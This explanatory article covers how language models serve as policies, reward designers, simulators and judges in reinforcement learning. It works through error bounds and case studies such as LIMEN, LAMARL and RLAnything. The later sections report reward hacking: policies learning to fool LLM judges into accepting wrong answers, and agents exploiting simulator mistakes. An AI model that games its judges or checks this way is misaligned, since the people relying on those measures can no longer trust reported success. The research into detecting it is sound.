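When a small student network learns by copying the actions of a language model teacher, its error is usually measured as the share ε of states in the teacher's own episodes where the two disagree. For episodes of *T* steps with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the student's total penalty exceeds the teacher's by at most *T*²ε, and that this gap can grow with the square of the episode length.

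The chance that the student departs from the teacher during the episode is at most *T*ε. After that it may be in states the teacher never visited, where nothing limits its mistakes, and it can lose up to 1 on each of the *T* steps. The student's expected loss therefore exceeds the teacher's by at most *T*²ε, in addition to any loss from the teacher's own mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item. When it uses its own output instead, a 1% error rate leads to about 0.5 expected mistakes in a sequence of 10 items and about 29 in a sequence of 100. The bound gives 1 and 100, so it overstates the growth, but expected mistakes still grow faster than the length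 of the sequence.

Their remedy, DAgger, trains the student on the states it actually reaches:

1. The student learns from a first set of the teacher's episodes.
2. The student then acts, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken.
3. The system adds these labels to the data and retrains the student.
4. After several rounds, it keeps the student that did best on a validation set.

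If the student now disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of its *own* states, its extra cost is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by replacing the student with the teacher one step at a time, starting from the end of the episode. Each of the *T* replacements changes the expected cost by at most *u*ε.

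The benefit of corrections depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. A wrong turn in DoorKey wastes about two steps, so with *u* = 2, *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from *T*²ε = 100 to *uT*ε = 2. Buying the wrong product in WebShop ends the episode, so *u* can be as large as the whole return, and corrections may not improve the bound. A language model that picks every action itself also makes its errors in states that its own actions led to, so the *uT*ε bound applies to it too, with ε measured against a good policy.

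Language-model agents also drift away from the teacher's states. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that this drift gets worse over the course of an episode. In its method, the student starts each episode and the expert finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher turn by turn and reports consistent gains for software-engineering agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

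Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, for a given number of demonstrations, growth can be linear rather than quadratic even without corrections. Their result requires a deterministic teacher, a student that uses the same network at every step and can represent the teacher, and training with the logarithmic loss (the usual loss for predicting a choice). That loss limits the chance that the student and teacher disagree anywhere in the episode, so the errors don't multiply with the episode's length. On a walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to make episode lengths comparable, longer episodes did not make the student worse.

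Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the teacher samples its actions at random. Anyone training a policy to copy a language model's actions should therefore consider recording the model's most probable action instead of a random sample.

### A description that leaves something out

An information processor loses return when it gives the same description to states that need different actions. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, measured this with *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Suppose that, whenever two states share a description, the Q-values of each action differ by at most ε. An agent that solves the simplified task perfectly and acts on that solution in the real one then loses at most

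$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The simplified task averages over states with the same description, which shifts Q-values by up to ε. The shift recurs at later steps, so the total error is at most ε/(1−γ).
2. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. It may overrate that action and underrate the best one, so one decision loses at most 2ε/(1−γ).
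3. The agent makes such a decision at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

Q-values are hard to know before solving the task. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for states with similar rewards and transitions, and a designer can check that similarity more easily. This bound grows with the number of states and the cube of the effective horizon. For a task with 100 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1,800, while the agent can earn at most 10.

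In experiments by Abel and colleagues, performance did not always change as smoothly as the formula. In Taxi, a gridworld where the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, merging states did not reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance dropped sharply. With γ = 0.95, the bound at that point was already 20, the highest possible return. They attribute the drop to losing information the agent needs to reach the goal. In randomly generated tasks with many good policies, performance declined gradually. DoorKey resembles Taxi, because an agent that can't tell whether it holds the key may never receive a reward.

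### From γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99

The table sets every error to 0.01 and uses an episode length of *T* = 1/(1−γ) for copied actions.

| What is wrong | What the 0.01 measures | Bound on lost return | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Largest error in the reward for one step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 2 | 10 times |
| Transitions | Largest share of probability on wrong next states | 2γδ/(1−γ)² | 1.8 | 198 | 110 times |
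| Copied actions | Share of the teacher's states where the student disagrees | *T*²ε | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| State description | Largest gap in Q-values between merged states | 2ε/(1−γ)² | 2 | 200 | 100 times |
| *Highest possible return* | | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 | 10 times |

The reward bound stays at 2% of the highest possible return, while the other three rise from 10–20% to at least 100%, at which point they rule nothing out. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a discounted bound for copied actions that also grows with 1/(1−γ)², so the result does not depend on a fixed episode length.

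These figures compare growth with the horizon but do not rank the roles, because an error of 0.01 is an amount of reward in one row, a probability in another and a difference in return in the last. A judge could easily be off by 0.3 while a good simulator misplaces only 0.001 of the probability. With γ = 0.99, the bounds would be 60 for the judge and about 20 for the simulator, the reverse of the order in the table. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reward error as less severe than transition error, which is true of the growth rate but not of every combination of reward and simulator.

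The meaning of ε can change even within one role. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) measures ε, the student's disagreement, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its bound grows with √ε, so ε must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

Sparse rewards limit the harm from errors in longer tasks. In DoorKey, the total reward for an episode is at most 1, so an agent that goes off course loses at most 1, however many steps remain. If a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of states, the chance that it departs from the teacher at least once in a 30-step episode is at most 30%, so the expected loss is at most 0.3. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives a similar limit for simulators. Over *H* steps, the error in a predicted final reward is at most the smaller of 1 and *H* times the error per step, plus any error in scoring the final state.

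That paper's alternative is to predict the final reward of each candidate action directly instead of simulating the steps. If each prediction is off by at most ε, the candidate with the highest predicted reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many steps there are. But predicting the outcome of 30 steps may be much harder than predicting the outcome of one, so ε could be larger.

### Why a small average error gives no protection

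The reward bound and the simulation lemma assume a limit on the error at *every* state. A language model's errors are often rare but as large as possible. A yes-or-no judge with a single false positive has ε = 1, however accurate it is elsewhere. A simulator that keeps the door locked after a correct toggle has δ = 1. In both cases, the bound exceeds the highest possible return.

The builder of a simulator usually knows only its average error on some test set. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) also uses an average, but over the states and actions that the policy produces inside the simulator, so it changes as the policy learns. Suppose a DoorKey simulator predicts 999 of 1,000 test transitions correctly, and its one mistake is to open the locked door for an agent without the key. Early in training, the agent rarely benefits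 from this. Once it has learned to skip the key, every episode depends on the mistake, and the policy fails every time in the real environment.

Better accuracy makes such cases less damaging but does not eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a simulator's ranking of policies differs at all from the real ranking, and neither ranking is trivial, then the two rankings put some pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds for tasks with finitely many states and actions, even among near-optimal policies, and there is a parallel result for wrong rewards. The reversals may be too small to matter, which is why the safe-horizon result allows a margin.

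*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often optimising a wrong reward eventually reduces the true one, using gridworlds and other small artificial tasks. The researchers mixed a true reward with a random one in varying proportions and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. This measure counts only falls from an earlier peak, so the other 80.7% include policies that were poor throughout. The random errors in these experiments may also differ from a language model's errors, which tend to follow patterns.

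Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why training on a wrong reward can eventually lower the true one. They represent each policy as a point in a many-sided shape. The point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Return is a linear function on this shape, so training moves the policy towards a corner. At first, the directions that raise the wrong reward mostly raise the true one too. Near the boundary, the policy can move in fewer directions, and the one that still raises the wrong reward can lower the true one. The researchers used this analysis to derive a rule for stopping training early.

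A designer can search for the harmful errors in a simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats training as a game in which one player looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most, and the other corrects the simulator. The paper shows that this search is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The system then collects real data from the states that policy visits. On continuous-control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

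### Which errors real experience can correct

Bad advice is the easiest error to correct, provided the reward comes from the environment. The agent can then learn to prefer a better route than the one advised, as long as it keeps exploring and the weight on the advice decreases over time.

Real steps can also correct a simulator's errors, but more simulated steps can't. A simulator that opens the door without the key will do so each time the agent tries it, so further practice reinforces the agent's mistake. Simulated responses can also drift further from reality during training as the agent explores unfamiliar states. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this "hallucination drift". A single real attempt at the locked door exposes the error. The designer can retrain the simulator on such real steps or train the policy on them directly, as DreamGym did at the end of training. These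 steps also need a real reward, because a reward from the same language model could repeat its mistake.

A lossy description is harder to correct, because more real experience only gives the agent a better estimate of the average result over the states it can't tell apart. The designer has to add the missing feature or give the policy a memory.

Real experience alone doesn't help when the reward is wrong. The agent that keeps the key collects its 0.01 per step in the real environment just as it did in simulation, and nothing it observes contradicts that number. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a general version of this. In its example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. Without some assumption about how errors arise, the robot can't tell whether that reward or the one for baking a cake is corrupt.

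The missing information has to come from a measure of true success that doesn't use the suspect reward, such as whether the agent reached the green square. Someone also has to act on that measure by revising the reward, adding the true reward to it or keeping the checkpoint with the highest true success. Each checkpoint needs enough episodes to show a decline. With 50 episodes per checkpoint, a fall in success from 80% to 60% is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so a smaller decline could easily go unnoticed.

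## Choosing a role and combining roles

Bounds on lost return can't show which role would help with a particular task. The most useful experiment on that question is probably the one Jaswal and colleagues ran with LIMEN, the search system from May 2026. They tested three versions on five tasks, one that wrote only observation code, one that wrote only reward code and one that wrote both. All three had the same search budget and training settings.

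### Observations, rewards or both

Three of the tasks are gridworlds. The agent must pick up an object (easy), place one object next to another (medium), or carry out a sequence of such steps across four rooms (hard). In the other two, a robot arm tracks a moving point and a four-legged robot holds its position while something pushes it. After each search, Jaswal and colleagues retrained agents with the best code, using ten random seeds.

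With both kinds of code, success reached 99%, 99% and 85% on the gridworlds, 45% on arm tracking and 48% on the pushed robot. With reward code alone, it was 19% on the medium gridworld and 1% on the hard one, and with observation code alone, it was 0% on arm tracking. An agent with the original observations and a reward only for success failed on everything except the easiest task.

Writing both observation code and reward code was not always best. Observation code alone reached 100% on the easy gridworld, and reward code alone reached 70% on arm tracking, compared with 45% with both. The arm's raw state already included what the policy needed, so the agent lacked only a reward it could learn from. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search hurt results on arm tracking by producing a needlessly complex observation of 94 numbers.

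The gridworld results probably overstate the value of better features. The default observation covers a 7×7 window around the agent, but the generated code could scan the whole grid and report where objects were even when they were out of view. Some of the gain therefore came from extra information, which a deployed agent might not have.

The main results also rest on one search per task. On the hard gridworld, Jaswal and colleagues ran five searches, and the main result comes from the best one. On arm tracking, the best candidate from the joint search scored 67% during the search and 45% when retrained for the same number of steps, which shows how much luck can raise the top score among 30 candidates.

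Feedback greatly improved LIMEN's results. Thirty programs written independently averaged 2.1% on the medium gridworld and 0.8% on the hard one, and even the best fell far short of the search's result. In BIRD's tests, by contrast, writing all the reward functions at once often worked about as well as revising them. LIMEN may depend more on revision because its two pieces of code have to work together.

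Whether reward code or observation code helps more can also depend on the learning algorithm. *LERO* (2025) describes a system that writes both kinds of code for teams of agents. On one task, reward code alone improved the results of MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, by 33.3%, and observation code alone improved them by 22.1%. With QMIX, a value-based algorithm, observation code helped more, improving results by 41.7%.

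### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest starting from the obstacle to learning and choosing the role afterwards:

1. **Find what blocks learning.** Run a few short trainings, each with one difficulty removed by hand. If adding the true values of the relevant quantities raises success, the problem is the input. If a rough progress reward raises it, the problem is the reward. If the agent learns when episodes start close to the goal but not from the usual start, it rarely reaches the goal by chance, so advice or intermediate rewards may help. If the agent learns well but real steps run out, consider a simulator. Use the learning algorithm of the final system, since LERO's results depended on it.
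2. **Probe the model's knowledge.** Drop a role if the model fails the matching probe, unless somebody can put the missing facts in the prompt. Test each role separately, because models in the Klissarov study could recognise progress in games they played badly.
3. **Rule out roles by latency and budget.** Compare the model's response time with the time available for each decision, then multiply the number of calls by the price. Include the training that a search requires, which made reward code the cheapest option in a fast simulator and an expensive one on a robot.
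4. **Run the cheapest remaining candidate against a baseline without the model.** Give the baseline as many environment steps as the whole search used.
5. **Check true success.** Retrain the winner with new seeds and judge it by a measure that played no part in choosing it. If it fails, return to the first step.

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, reach a similar view on latency for factory control. They favour small trained policies for frequent decisions, and language models for drafting rewards and slower planning. Their ratings are based on their own reading of the literature, and they allow that faster models may change this division of roles.

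One poor result in the fourth step is weak evidence against a role. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average generated reward function fails, so a builder needs several runs to find a good one. It also found that low-cost models could produce functions as good as those from larger models.

A failed run is more informative if the builder wrote down beforehand what should happen. In *FARL* (2026), a system that designs observations, rewards and the learner together, a proposed reward can come with a prediction about behaviour. For example, a reward for starting to lift an object should lead to more lifts, and a reward for keeping hold of it should lead to longer grasps. If the robot lifts more often but still drops the object, the lifting reward worked as intended and something else is missing.

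The table lists the uses, requirements and checks for each role. The reward designer and the generator each have two entries because the forms of each role differ so much.

| Role | Best use | Calls needed | Knowledge needed | Main failure | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information processor | Language, images or raw codes that are hard to learn from | One per instruction, a few for feature code, or one per step for vectors | Which features matter | The description omits something the policy needs | Find states with the same description that need different actions |
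| Reward designer, code | Sparse rewards where a program can measure progress | Usually tens per search | What counts as progress and how the environment represents it | Bonuses pay more than finishing | Compute the return of recorded successes and near misses |
| Reward designer, scores | Progress that is easy to see but hard to program | One per episode or step, or thousands of comparisons | Which outcome is closer to the goal | Convincing failures earn reward | Score each kind of failure by the untrained policy |
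| Decision-maker | Tasks where random exploration rarely succeeds, or with time to think | One per decision, or one every *k* steps | Which action is good | Wrong or late actions | Compare its choices with an expert's while the clock runs |
| Generator, simulator | Real steps that are slow, expensive or irreversible | One per simulated step, or a few to write code | What happens next | Actions that work only in the simulation | Replay simulated successes in the real environment |
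| Generator, explanations | People who need to understand a trained policy | One per explanation | How to connect actions with reasons | A plausible but false reason | Change the named feature and see whether the action changes |

### A fast robot arm with a simulator

Suppose a robot arm has to keep its gripper within 2 cm of a moving point, making 50 decisions a second, and the builder has a fast simulator. This is close to LIMEN's tracking task. In short trials, the agent would learn nothing from a reward for success alone but would improve with a rough reward for being near the target. The simulator already provides the joint angles and the target's position, so the agent doesn't need a language model to interpret its input.

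A language model is too slow to choose the robot arm's actions every 20 milliseconds. It would also be a poor substitute for a simulator that already runs thousands of copies of the arm. The remaining options are to have it write the reward code or judge the arm's behavior.

A judge would probably add computation without improving the final policy. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, compares a small network that detects success with a vision-language model judge that scores progress. The judge sped up early learning but made collecting experience take about three times as long, and the final policies performed similarly.

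The builder should therefore start with reward code and leave the observations alone. The main term of the reward that LIMEN's joint search found for this task shows what such code can do. With *d* as the distance to the target in metres, it is

$$0.6\,e^{-\frac12 (d/0.02)^2} + 0.3\,e^{-\frac12 (d/0.05)^2} + 0.1\,e^{-\frac12 (d/0.15)^2}$$

This gives 0.014 at 30 cm, 0.12 at 10 cm and 0.74 at 2 cm. The widest curve guides the arm when it is far away, and the narrowest rewards it for closing the last centimetre. A success test that requires an average error below 2 cm over 500 steps gives an untrained arm no such guidance.

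If the search is as large as LIMEN's, which trains each of 30 candidates on three seeds for 15 million steps per seed, a fair baseline also gets the total of 1.35 billion steps. The final test measures tracking error, first with new seeds and then on the physical arm.

Several facts would change the choice:

- If the arm had to fold cloth seen only through cameras, a judge that compares images would be the better start.
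- If the policy's input left out the target's position, reward code could not make up for it, and the builder would need observation code as well.
- Without a simulator, every candidate reward would have to train on the robot. Revising a controller between episodes, as Kumar's system does, would need far fewer trials.
- If the job consisted of many stages, a language model could choose among trained skills every few seconds while fast policies moved the arm.

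The setup needs to be checked again when the task changes, even if the language model's role stays the same. When Jaswal and colleagues retrained the arm on a wider target path with the same code, its success rate fell from 53.9% to 29.9%.

### A web agent with a costly environment

Now suppose a company wants an agent to order parts from a supplier's website. Pages take seconds to load, nobody can undo an order, and the supplier offers no test copy of the site. A two-second delay per decision is acceptable, so latency doesn't rule out any of the roles, but the agent can gather little real experience to learn from.

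The cheapest option is a frontier model that chooses actions without further training, with a person approving each purchase. If it succeeds often enough and the company places few orders, the builder doesn't need to try other options.

Training becomes worthwhile if the volume of orders makes a frontier model too expensive, or if the company has to run a small model on its own machines. The small model would need thousands of practice episodes, so a simulator is the natural choice. The builder would fine-tune the simulator on recorded visits, including failed ones, and finish training the small model on a limited number of real episodes, as DreamGym did. The recordings need to include details such as stock, prices and account settings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that without a detailed starting state, its simulations were less accurate and agents gained less from them.

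Success in a simulator does not always carry over, as Li and colleagues' replays showed. One cause, described in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), is that a simulator made by prompting a language model can invent a false result and then stay consistent with it, so the agent reaches its goal in a state that does not exist. The builder can replay each simulated success on the supplier's site up to the last click and have a person check the basket. The baselines are the untrained small model and the same model trained to imitate the recordings.

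The builder should reverse this choice if they have a test copy of the site that they can reset, because the agent could then practise on real responses and earn rewards from real outcomes. The builder should also reverse it if they have access to the site's rules, because they could then use a simulator written as code. If the supplier redesigned the site every month, the recordings would go out of date, and the untrained frontier model would look better again.

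### LAMARL: a policy and a reward from one model

Some tasks have more than one obstacle. *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both a simple policy and a reward for a team of robots that must spread evenly over a given shape without colliding. Each robot senses only its surroundings.

The model first lists the constraints of the task. From this list it writes a *prior policy* that adds three forces, one towards the shape, one away from close neighbours and one that matches the neighbours' speed. It also writes a reward of 1 for a robot that is inside the shape, free of collisions and finished with exploring, and 0 otherwise. Each robot's network then learns to maximise

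$$Q(o, a) - \alpha\,(a - a_{\text{prior}})^2$$

where *Q* is the estimated return of action *a* given observation *o*. The second term pulls the robot towards the prior policy. Suppose that near the best action *a*\*, the estimate falls off as −*c*(*a* − *a*\*)². The maximum then lies at

$$a = \frac{c\,a^* + \alpha\,a_{\text{prior}}}{c + \alpha}$$

When α = *c*, the robot settles on an action halfway between the best action and the prior's action. The prior can therefore keep a trained robot from taking the best action unless α shrinks over time, as the weight on advice does in LLM4Teach.

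With 30 simulated robots, LAMARL covered 58.4% of the shape's cells on average, about the same as a control method that experts designed by hand (58.2%). Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward reached 56.3%, but it had no prior policy, so the comparison doesn't show that the generated reward was better than the hand-written one.

Zhu and colleagues report that the prior improved sample efficiency by 185.9% on average, but this figure is the ratio of training episodes needed without the prior to those needed with it. For the letter R, training took 1,360 episodes without the prior and 720 with it, which they count as 188.9%. Training with the prior was therefore about 1.86 times as fast on average. For the letters L and T, robots without the prior still collided after 4,000 episodes, so the generated reward was not enough by itself. The prior was not tested by itself, so the reward's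 contribution is unknown.

The method also needs more preparation than the label "fully automated" suggests. In 200 attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview produced correct functions 68.5% of the time when the prompt included guiding questions and a library of basic functions. The rate fell to 40% without the questions and to 2.5% without the library.

Both functions come from the same list of constraints, so one omission can affect both. If the model left collisions off the list, the prior would not avoid them and the reward would not penalise them. The same model also reviews the functions and might miss the omission again. A separate count of collisions would reveal the omission at once.

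### When policy, judge and environment are all language models

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the policy, as a judge of each step and as an editor that makes tasks easier or harder. For OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the policy and the judge both start from the same 8-billion-parameter model. For ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model judges a 7-billion-parameter policy. The agent interacts with the actual software and game, not with a language model's simulation of them.

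The reward for step *i* combines the true outcome *O*, which is 1 for success and −1 for failure, with *m* verdicts from the judge, each also 1 or −1:

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j}$$

The average verdict lies between −1 and 1, so the judge can cancel the true outcome but can't reverse it. If the agent succeeds and the verdicts are 1, 1 and −1, the step's reward is 1.33. The true outcome corrects the judge as well as the policy, because the judge's reward for each verdict is that verdict multiplied by the step's reward. Here, the two favourable verdicts each receive 1.33 and the unfavourable one receives −1.33.

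Success rates on the same kinds of task as in training rose with each addition:

| What changes during training | OSWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| Policy and judge | 49.6% | 55.6% |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% |

Most of the gain came from training the policy. In a further test, the policy learned better from the trained judge's verdicts alone than from real outcomes alone, though the judge had learned from real outcomes.

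Simia's loop has no such anchor, because its simulator also decides whether the agent succeeded. Suppose someone changes DoorKey so that a ball opens the door and the key does nothing. A language model unaware of the change would fetch the key as the policy, open the door as the simulator, and approve the result as the judge. The agent would have a perfect success rate in the logs but fail to open the real door. Three models from different companies could easily make the same mistake, since all have learned that keys open doors.

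Sharing a model between roles can still be useful if real data corrects it. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trains a language model to predict the next state, scoring each prediction by its similarity to the real next state, and then trains the same model to act. The success rate was 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ²-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for reinforcement learning without the first stage. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) reports a related benefit from sharing internal representations. Performance fell in all three test environments when its world model and policy used separate representations with an adapter between them.

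### Do separate models catch each other's errors?

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those verdicts. The required format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Acceptance did not inflate when the reward came from checking answers against the true ones instead.

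Zhou then gave the answers to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The panel of three judges did better than any single judge but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shared errors explain only part of this. Together the judges accepted 581 wrong answers, but each was so lenient that they would have accepted about 497 even if their mistakes had been independent.

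The panel lost much of its advantage when it was used as the reward. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

A judge from the policy's own model family can be harder to fool than one from another family. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems against a range of fixed judges. Late in training, the smallest policy got 47% of its wrong answers past Qwen2.5-7B, 76% past Llama-3.1-8B and 89% past OLMo-2-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was probably fooled least often because it was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. Across all 12 pairs of policy and judge, more accurate judges tended to be harder to fool, but 12 pairs are too few to rule out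 other explanations.

Judges can also share unjustified doubts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the other such capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, 85% for one trained model and 95% for another. Overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal, so only a breakdown by question type revealed the problem.

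Yue and Vance got better results without a separate judge. They rewarded the model for giving the majority answer among samples it had generated before training. This earned almost the same true reward as training with the answer key and preserved about nine in ten of the capitals. Because the samples were fixed, the policy could not learn to influence them as Zhou's policy did.

Sharing weights between roles has some theoretical support. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a planner, a judge and an editor that share most of their weights. If the planner's training changes those weights to exploit the judge, it also changes the judge, and the judge's own training counteracts the change. The paper proves, under a simplified account of small updates, that this allows less reward hacking than using three separate models. The proof doesn't cover a false belief that all three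 roles shared from the start.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using models from different providers or with different architectures does not guarantee that they will fail independently. It cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantial dependence between their errors.

In Zhou's tests, changing how the judge works made a larger difference than changing which model did the judging. When asked to recompute the solution, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before using the one it was shown cut this to 1.2%. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't falsely accept answers at a rate higher than its own error rate, about 7% here. The method needs a judge that can do the task and an answer that it can compare. On programming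 problems, the method made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse.

Before adding a second judge, a builder can measure how many of the first judge's mistakes it would catch. Suppose each judge accepts 40 of 200 known failures. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about eight of the same failures. If both accept 30, the second judge catches only ten of the first one's 40 mistakes. The test should also include correct episodes, counted separately, to find any that both judges doubt. It needs to be repeated on the trained policy's episodes, because training can produce failures that both judges accept.
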